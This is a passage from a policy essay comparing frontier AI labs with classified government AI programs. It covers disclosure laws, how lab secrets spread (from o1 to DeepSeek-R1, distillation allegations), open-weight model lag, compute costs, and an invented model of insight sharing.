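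Incident reports are one of the few disclosures to government that the law requires. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are not public records, so residents can't read what the state learns from them about the dangers of unreleased models. These duties, too, apply only to developers above SB 53's compute threshold.

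The EU can request technical documents about models that a company puts on the European market, but this right may not cover a model that stays inside an American lab.

Private briefings can cover more than any of these, because a company can share a discovery that no law or contract mentions. They also depend most on goodwill, though a company that refuses a request knows that the government can impose export controls and cancel contracts. Intelligence agencies may be taking a larger role. President Trump has chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency.

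### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a legal right to much of what AI labs now give it voluntarily. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

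Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would replace the private requests of 2026 with a formal decision. Companies would not need approval for models they kept for their own use, so this requirement by itself would do little about unreleased frontier models.

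The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the companies because it would place government evaluators inside them. The evaluators might see how a lab works as well as how a finished model behaves. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

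## How company secrets still get out

Competitors can't demand a lab's secrets, as a regulator may one day be able to, but they often learn them within months. An insight's shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it. The method behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is the best case for measuring shelf life because its early version, announcement and first public replication can all be dated approximately.

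### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI had an early version of o1, called Q*, by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024.

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing before answering. The model's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. On AIME, a hard exam for high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

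DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months later, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| What a rival would want to know | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the approach works | Yes, with exam scores | Yes, with exam scores |
| General approach | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | The same |
| Learning algorithm | Withheld | Published |
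| How the model earned rewards | Withheld | Published |
| Order of the training stages | Withheld | Published |
| The model's reasoning | Summaries and a few full samples | Visible to anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Withheld | Published |

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any human-written examples:

1. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text.
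2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
3. A program scored the answers. It compared final answers to math problems with the correct ones, ran computer code against test cases, and checked that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer.
4. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compared each score with the average for that question. It then adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

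GRPO calculates how strongly to reinforce answer *i* from its score *r* with this formula:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are right, each right answer gets only +0.58. The algorithm therefore reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare.

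R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. The company added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a round of reinforcement learning, training on selected outputs, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

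DeepSeek later expanded the paper, and the longer version gives settings such as the learning rate and the number of questions in each step. It also warns that the limit on how far a single step can change the model slows learning if set too low and makes training unstable if set too high. A rival without that warning might have to learn this from failed runs.

Fourteen months passed between Q* and R1, close to the one year of secrecy that the Defense Science Board's task force thought in 1970 that officials could count on. Only the last four of those months came after OpenAI announced that the approach worked. DeepSeek researchers already had the algorithm, GRPO, which they had published in early 2024, but o1's results gave other labs a strong reason to try reinforcement learning on a large scale.

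*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something is possible, others work harder to do it too. The essay also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, the most valuable part of the secret may have been that such models were possible, which the announcement itself revealed.

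OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, before R1 came out. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142 on Epoch's capability index, about the same as o1 but five points below o3. However, R1 probably took much less computation to train than o1. Epoch estimates 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for R1 and, much more speculatively, ten times that for o1.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and they also talk to people at other labs. Buck and Anders report hearing good gossip about one lab from friends at another, and occasionally what seem to be leaks of important secrets. They also heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other labs already knew about its work on reasoning.

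Meta's hiring spree for a new AI lab is a rough test of how much a company can learn from the people it hires. On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. That was almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. But Meta is also one of the world's biggest buyers of chips, so we can't tell from the score how much of its recovery came from what the new staff knew.

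People move in both directions, and the richest labs pay more. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Companies have found it hard to stop leaks in court. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there, including source code related to its chatbot, Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the lawsuit in February 2026 and dismissed a revised version on June 15, this time permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that, in Lin's view, xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

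Judge Lin dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling addressed only xAI's allegations, so it does not settle whether any files left the company. It is difficult for any lab to show that a rival knowingly obtained or used its information while rivals keep their methods secret.

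There is little public evidence of outright theft of training methods. A successful thief would not announce it, and a lab that noticed might not disclose it. The charges over the recorder at OpenAI are unproven. RAND's security levels describe what experts think spies could do, not known thefts.

### Rediscovery and clues in the product

Labs also find the same things independently. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, rules for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, so DeepMind revealed a secret that all three labs had. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also independently found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

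A partial description of a system can be enough to help outsiders build a similar one. When DeepMind first presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, outsiders knew the general design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, and the two teams published their papers on the same day in July 2021. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average score on the field's main competition at 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that it used about half as much compute. The withheld details, AlphaFold 2's extra compute or both may explain the difference in scores.

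Outsiders can also learn about a model by using it. A small model usually answers faster and costs less to run than a large one, so speed and price give clues to its size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, though neither company published a figure. Such estimates can be far off, as Nesov's were for Claude, and they don't show how the company trained the model. Other researchers compare the words that models overuse. A sudden change in a model's word choices may suggest that its developer began training it on another company's output, but Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

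Developers of open-weight models publish much more than closed labs do, though they still tend to keep their mix of training data secret. DeepSeek published the GRPO training method and an efficient form of attention, both of which anyone could use, including OpenAI and Google. Because the frontier labs read the same papers, this openness helps everyone improve but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between those labs and their competitors.

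### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

Distillation is different because it transfers a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models (800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each). The results show what survives:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science |
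|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold. A distilled model may do well on the tests it trained for and badly on other tasks. To reason well across many tasks, a company still needs to do its own reinforcement learning. A lab can prevent rivals from distilling its strongest models by not selling access to them.

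On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

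According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through resellers, known as transfer stations, that hid where the requests came from. When an American lab blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but they objected that the companies had broken the labs' terms of use and made distillation the core of their strategy. They advised American labs to subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful for training.

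In the fastest alleged case, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Both models date from around mid-2026, so if the allegation is true, some of Fable's abilities reached a competitor within a few months at most.

Some dates in the accusation against DeepSeek conflict. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, the model on which it built R1. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek may have used the later models for later versions of its own, since it updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December.

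The list omits o1 but includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which existed before R1, so DeepSeek could have trained on their answers. But neither model wrote the kind of long reasoning that made o1 better, and OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning. Distillation may therefore have made R1 cheaper, but it is a weak explanation for how DeepSeek learned to train a reasoning model. GRPO and DeepSeek's own experiments explain that better.

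China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

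The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies had conceded, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies hid who they were. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. That would be true of a company that only distilled, since a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, but DeepSeek also invents its own methods.

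### How far open-weight models trail

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is the best regular measure of how quickly a lab's advantage disappears. Epoch AI has measured it several times and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of models' skill at hacking and defending computer systems, published as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

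| When published | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

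The latest estimates put open models four months behind closed ones in general ability and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The trend depends on the skill and on who measures it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have matched.

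Even Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag depends on the method. The open models were 8 points behind on its index, and Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since o1. At that pace, the gap would be almost seven months of progress.

The gap may also be larger than it appears on these tests, because developers can tune their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, which also used private tests, concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That estimate might be too high, since outside companies sometimes run open-weight models badly. All these figures also leave out unreleased models. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that matches it four months after release is seven months behind.

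Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but some Chinese models are closed. Since 2023, the best Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI.

### What a lead is worth in computing power

A lead in methods can be converted into computing power. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, and a lab's secret methods put it *m* months ahead. A rival using the older methods would need more compute by at most this factor:

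*g*^(*m*/12)

RAND's figures for 2012 to 2023 give a *g* of about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a *g* of about six in four steps:

1. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability.
2. They compared models from the same generation of Meta's Llama, which shared a training recipe but used different amounts of compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute rose by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.
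3. They found that, at a fixed amount of compute, the ability of frontier models rose by about 0.297 units a year.
4. They divided 0.297 by 0.168 and raised *e* to the result, which gives about six.

| Lead | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times the compute | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |

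A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost roughly $140 million at the chip prices and speeds used earlier for Anthropic. A rival four months behind would pay about $200 million at the threefold rate or $250 million at the sixfold rate. A rich company or government could afford the difference.

These figures are upper bounds because *g* includes everything the field learns in a year, and the rival already knows the part that others have published. If public work accounted for half the progress, measured on the logarithmic scale that Ho and colleagues use, a four-month lead at sixfold annual progress would be worth about 1.35 times the compute instead of 1.8 times. The rival also makes discoveries that the leader lacks, and a leader seldom keeps every insight secret for the whole period.

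The bound depends on *g*, however, and Ho and colleagues' estimates of it ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. A four-month lead might therefore be equivalent to having anywhere from 1 to 3.7 times the compute. The formula also assumes that extra compute can replace a missing idea and that ideas arrive steadily. Reasoning models did not fit either assumption. GPT-4.5 was better than o1 at predicting text but scored lower on the capability index. After o1, the best models improved by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. For a few months, the method behind o1 was probably worth far more than the formula suggests.

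Any advantage also shrinks with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens after someone demonstrates a new AI capability. Copying it usually gets cheaper over time because chips and training methods improve and more people learn how it works. In the model, each government, company or criminal group weighs the capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worthwhile, and anyone trying to limit access has more of them to watch.

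If algorithms improved sixfold a year and everyone could use them, the $140 million training run would cost about $23 million a year later and $4 million after two years. Secrecy slows this decline because rivals have to find the better algorithms themselves, but it doesn't stop chips from getting cheaper. Sytsma concludes that measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, provide limited time. He recommends using that time to build defenses and to control the other things a person needs to cause harm with AI capabilities.

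### How much "secret sauce" the labs have

Buck and Anders doubt that the labs have much "secret sauce". Their median guess is that working inside a frontier lab is as useful as seeing everything outsiders will know 2.5 months later. They point out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. They think the Chinchilla scaling laws and reinforcement learning on written reasoning were real secrets, but both are now public, and they suspect fewer such secrets remain.

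Their estimate has two limits. First, they asked what would help a safety researcher, who can ignore a trick that halves training costs, though a rival building a model would badly want it. Second, they think that because of compartmentalization, an employee closes only somewhat more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. If the 2.5 months represent that share, a company's full lead would be just under five months.

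Others think private insights now drive progress. The strongest evidence is Kaplan's statement that better algorithms had improved Claude more than extra compute, although his company has an interest in appearing inventive. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could learn everything important from papers and gossip, they would need fewer experiments. But Epoch thinks computing power, more than algorithms, determines which companies can compete at the frontier.

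Buck and Anders acknowledge the main weakness in their argument, which is that developers probably trained many open-weight models on the outputs of closed ones. An open model can therefore match a closed one while its developer's methods remain well behind. This makes the four-month gap a better measure of how long customers wait for a comparable open model than of how long methods stay secret.

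A public laboratory could help test how much commercial labs' secret methods matter by training a model using only published methods and no text written by closed models, with as much compute as a recent Claude model used. If the model came close to Claude on new tests, the secret methods could not add much.

An independent evaluator could also measure each lab's loss on the same private collection of text and compare it with the compute the lab used. The loss charts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't allow this comparison. The labs would have to trust the evaluator with one of the numbers they guard most closely.

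The labs' own restrictions may provide the simplest evidence. If labs withhold their strongest models or degrade the answers they give suspected distillers, companies that depend on distillation should fall behind, while companies with equally good methods should keep pace. The cybersecurity gap may be an early sign, since it was four to seven months in AISI's tests and six to seven in Epoch's after Anthropic had restricted Mythos. But the two groups used different tests, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

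## Whether both sides are now secret organizations

The openness argument depends on the claim that the frontier labs are open, and by 2026 that is only partly true. The labs still publish some research and sell products that anyone can examine, but they withhold most of what goes into their best models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists open research questions for AI policy, says that commercial interests increasingly keep algorithmic insights unpublished, and that governments and developers may need to restrict publication further, especially of the riskiest techniques.

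The corrected argument is:

1. Research moves faster when the organization doing it is open.
2. The frontier labs are partly closed.
3. State programs are closed.
4. So state programs lag behind the frontier labs to the extent that they are more closed than the labs.

The conclusion that closed state programs lag now depends on how much more closed they are than commercial labs, and nobody has measured that. People who accept that the labs have also become more secretive can still take at least four positions on whether state programs lag, and why.

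### Both sides are closed

An OpenAI researcher on a tented project can't publish the work or discuss it with a friend on another team, and neither can a mathematician on a classified project. If secrecy slows the mathematician's agency, it should slow OpenAI too, so anyone who still expects the agency to trail needs another reason, such as a smaller budget.

The two kinds of organization are also becoming more alike. In June 2026, a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Two months later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop AI, with many of its details confidential.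 Some company employees also work inside an agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

If commercial labs are now secret organizations too, there is one less reason to expect state programs to lag, but that doesn't show that state programs have caught up. The two sides may also differ in how much secrecy restricts their researchers. If a lab researcher can get an answer from another team in an afternoon and a classified researcher needs a week, secrecy still slows the classified program more.

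### Company secrecy is thinner

A researcher who leaves OpenAI can start at Anthropic the next month. Both companies are in California, where the law voids most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. The researcher can't legally take files or reveal trade secrets, but will remember which experiments failed. A scientist who leaves a classified program could be prosecuted for sharing that kind of knowledge. New staff can also start sooner at a commercial lab, because they don't need a security clearance, which can take months and usually requires citizenship.

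Customers also weaken secrecy at companies, whereas a classified program has no public users. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They find faults that the company's own testers missed and often describe them in public, where both OpenAI and its rivals can learn from them.

The best evidence for this position is how quickly company secrets become public. DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models about four months after OpenAI announced o1, while some secret cryptography from the 1970s stayed hidden for well over a decade.

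But company secrets leak mainly to other companies. Gossip at a San Francisco party may reach a rival lab within days, but it is much less likely to reach a researcher in a secure building in Maryland. The labs also guard their strongest work more closely. The people at Anthropic and OpenAI who told Mills about powerful internal models were describing systems that no customer can test. If the labs release a smaller share of what they build, they will become more like classified programs.

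### Compute, pay and talent mattered more

One view is that the frontier labs pulled ahead because they had more chips and could pay researchers more, and that openness made little difference. The transformer paper was public, but few organizations could afford to train GPT-3.

Epoch AI estimates each lab's computing power in H100 equivalents, which count different chips by how many Nvidia H100s would do the same work.

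| Lab | Computing power at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had only about 103,000 at the end of 2023, so its computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. Few public budgets grow that fast. The main US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000, well below what OpenAI and Anthropic pay even junior research scientists. Contractors can pay more, but they too need people who can get a clearance.

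Compute doesn't fully explain the ranking of the labs. OpenAI probably had almost 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet the models they released in early 2026 scored within about a point of each other on Epoch's capability index. Better methods seem able to make up for a difference of that size, but a tenfold difference would be much harder to overcome.

If this position is right, state programs would lag whether or not the labs published, so we can learn little about them from the labs' growing secrecy. A government could end the lag by spending more. The United States did that for the atomic bomb, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has called AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that only states had nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI and selling it widely. A government that wanted to dominate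 AI would have to outbid companies that already have the chips and the staff.

### A secret program that lived on open research

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin reached nearly the opposite conclusion from LeCun's. He argued that a secret government organization would always be ahead of public knowledge, because it could absorb everything others published without having to share its own discoveries. His precedent was cryptography, where agencies had used the same one-way flow of information. The paper dates from the late 2010s, when the companies published most of their methods.

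If Turchin was right about the open period, company secrecy hurts state programs by cutting off their access to published methods. A program that used to download a new training method now has to discover it, steal it, hire someone who knows it, or persuade a company to share it. American agencies can't simply spy on American companies, because the law restricts intelligence gathering inside the United States. A Chinese agency faces no such restriction when it targets an American lab, so the same secrecy may hinder it less.

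Turchin's "always" is too strong, because a program's staff must be able to use what they read, and no agency employs nearly as large a share of AI researchers as agencies once did of cryptographers. Turchin also expected a superpower to have far more money than any company and put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

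DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models still publish many of their methods. An American agency that wants to read how someone trained a strong recent model may now have to rely mostly on Chinese papers.

### A model of insight sharing

A small model shows how company secrecy could affect labs and state programs differently. Its numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

Suppose that five labs each discover 10 useful insights a year and that a state program discovers 4. No two organizations find the same insight, and the state program shares nothing. Let *s* be the share of a lab's insights that reaches each of the other labs, and *t* the share that reaches the state program. After a year they hold:

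Each lab: 10 + (4 × 10 × *s*)

State program: 4 + (5 × 10 × *t*)

| Invented case | Share reaching other labs | Share reaching the state | Each lab holds | State program holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open labs | 80% | 80% | 42 | 44 |
| Secretive labs, with the state as well informed as a rival lab | 30% | 30% | 22 | 19 |
| Secretive labs, with the state poorly informed | 30% | 10% | 22 | 9 |
| Secretive labs, with privileged access for the state | 30% | 50% | 22 | 29 |

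When the labs are open, the state program is slightly ahead, as Turchin expected. It discovers less than a lab does, but it learns from all five labs, while each lab learns from only the other four.

When the labs become secretive and the state is poorly informed, each lab has 22 insights instead of 42, a loss of nearly half. The state program loses four-fifths of its insights, so each lab ends up 13 ahead of it instead of 2 behind. Company secrecy can therefore slow everyone down and still improve the labs' position relative to an outsider.

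Most of that change comes from the state program's lack of informal channels. If the program heard as much as a rival lab does, it would trail by only 3 insights. Labs pick up the other 10 from one another through new hires, gossip and the like, which don't reach the program. To match secretive labs, it would need to learn 36% of their insights.

The model also shows why labs might become secretive even though openness would leave them all knowing more. Suppose four labs keep sharing 80% and the fifth cuts its sharing to 30% with labs and 10% with the state. The secretive lab still holds 42, because it can read what the others publish, while the other four labs and the state program fall to 37 each. A lab gains an advantage over the others by withholding its work, but if all five do so, each ends up with 22.

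The last row of the table, where the state overtakes the labs again, is the least realistic case at present. Governments mostly get access to models, and testing a model reveals few of the techniques behind it. Evaluators working inside the labs, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, might learn many more, but the law would have to let them pass the techniques on to a state program.

### What the model leaves out

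The state program loses its lead over open labs if its staff can't use enough of what they read. If they could apply only half of the labs' published insights, the program would effectively have 24 insights, far fewer than a lab's 42. It would need to apply 95% of the published insights to keep up with labs that used everything.

The model also assumes that everyone in an organization knows everything the organization knows. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas, and 22 insights make 231 possible pairs. If a lab divides its 22 insights equally between two teams that can't talk to each other, each team has 55 pairs, so the lab can try only 110 of the 231. A state program with 9 insights has 36 possible pairs, but only 9 if it divides the insights equally among three compartments. Compartments therefore do more damage to an organization that knows less and divides its knowledge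 more finely.

Secrecy gives the labs much less of a lead, however, when they all know the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption, and labs have also reached the same training techniques independently. If all five labs discovered the same 10 insights, and each insight had a 10% chance of reaching the state from each lab, the state program would learn about 41% of them, or about 4. With the 4 it discovered itself, it would have up to 8, compared with a lab's 10.

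Publishing might also change how much the labs discover. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race for a prize while their research puts everyone at risk. If every lab published its findings at once, they would all advance together, and no lab could get ahead by doing more research. In the paper's three-lab case, 0.06% of effort would then go to research, compared with 0.33% under a policy that removed only the race. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but they illustrate how openness could also slow progress, since a lab may work harder on discoveries that it can keep.

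In the invented model, secrecy would have to nearly double each lab's discoveries, from 10 to about 19 a year, to make up for what the labs stop learning from one another. The state program would benefit a little from the extra work and hold about 14 insights, compared with the labs' 42.

Nor are insights equally valuable. A state program that heard early about the method behind o1 could have done well with a short list.

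### A frontier lab and a classified program compared

The table compares a large American lab with a classified American program. Other countries' programs may differ, especially in what they can learn from spies and in how closely they work with companies.

| | Frontier lab | Classified program | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruits worldwide at very high pay | Recruits mostly citizens, who need clearances | Lab |
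| Reading | Public research, plus what new staff remember from rivals | Public research, plus foreign intelligence and private briefings from companies | Unclear |
| Internal talk | Fairly free on most projects, restricted on the most sensitive | Need-to-know rules and approved rooms | Lab, by less than before |
| Compute | Roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | Isolated data centers, short of the newest chips in 2026 | Lab |
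| Feedback from users | Around a billion people, in OpenAI's case | Cleared staff only | Lab |
| Best models for research | Unreleased models, as soon as they work | Company models, after approval and installation | Lab |

The difference in compute has become public largely through leaks. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the spy agencies. According to the story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and classified networks had too few of them for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use those versions there.

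Money alone wouldn't have fixed this quickly. The chips need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling, and classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones, so a cloud company can't assign its ordinary machines to secret work. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, although officials were moving $800 million from other uses in the meantime. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

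The rules that protect secrets also reduce what a program can learn from its users. The Defense Department has given 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). That is about one three-hundredth of OpenAI's audience, and the platform handles only unclassified work. Secure systems for classified questions often delete the questions and answers after each session, which protects the information but removes a record that developers could use to find out where a model fails.

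Access to the best models may matter more as AI does more of the research. Lab staff can use a new model long before its release, while government staff wait for the release and then for approval. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox.

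That would make the official twelve times as productive at home. The figure is one person's impression of office work, so it is weak evidence about classified research, but even a smaller difference would add up. Anthropic's private estimate was that AI had nearly doubled the speed of its own research. If AI doubled every lab's discoveries in the invented model and did nothing for the state, each secretive lab would hold 44 insights and the poorly informed state program 14, widening the labs' lead from 13 insights to 30.

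Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may voluntarily let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, according to Defense One. The arrangement is aimed at testing the models' hacking skills. A month of testing is useful for defending networks, but it doesn't give a classified research team the daily use of a model that the lab's own researchers have.

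### Models trained on secret data

Intelligence agencies have information that no company can buy, including intercepted messages and reports from covert sources. A classified program might use it to train models that contain facts no commercial model does. But training a model on secret documents conflicts with compartmentalization, because someone without permission to see the documents may be able to extract their contents with the right prompt.

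*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, who describes "kind of a Catch-22" in which a model that learns enough to be useful holds too much information, but one that learns less can't do its job.

Suppose an agency divides its secret data equally among 20 compartments. It could train one model on everything and allow only people cleared for all 20 compartments to use it, which would exclude nearly everyone. It could train 20 separate models, but each would learn from only 5% of the data. Or it could use a commercial model that has never trained on secret data and let it look up documents as needed.

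German describes how companies such as Unstructured and Ask Sage help agencies use the third approach, which is called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. An analyst working on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf.
2. The system searches a secure library that contains only documents the analyst may read.
3. It passes the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure machines.
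4. The model writes an answer based on those passages, and the system may then delete the session.

The analyst gets a useful answer, and a search for reports on secret agents in China returns nothing because the library contains none. But the model doesn't permanently learn anything from the documents, and it can't connect a phone call in one compartment with a shipment in another unless someone with access to both asks.

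An agency can have unique data and still be unable to turn much of it into a better general model, which weakens one of the best reasons to expect a state program to lead. The problem is smaller for narrow tools. A program that trains a model only to recognize one kind of radio signal may need data from a single compartment, and everyone who uses the tool may already have access to that data. If state programs are ahead of the companies anywhere, it is more likely to be in specialized work like this.

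### What public evidence shows about who leads

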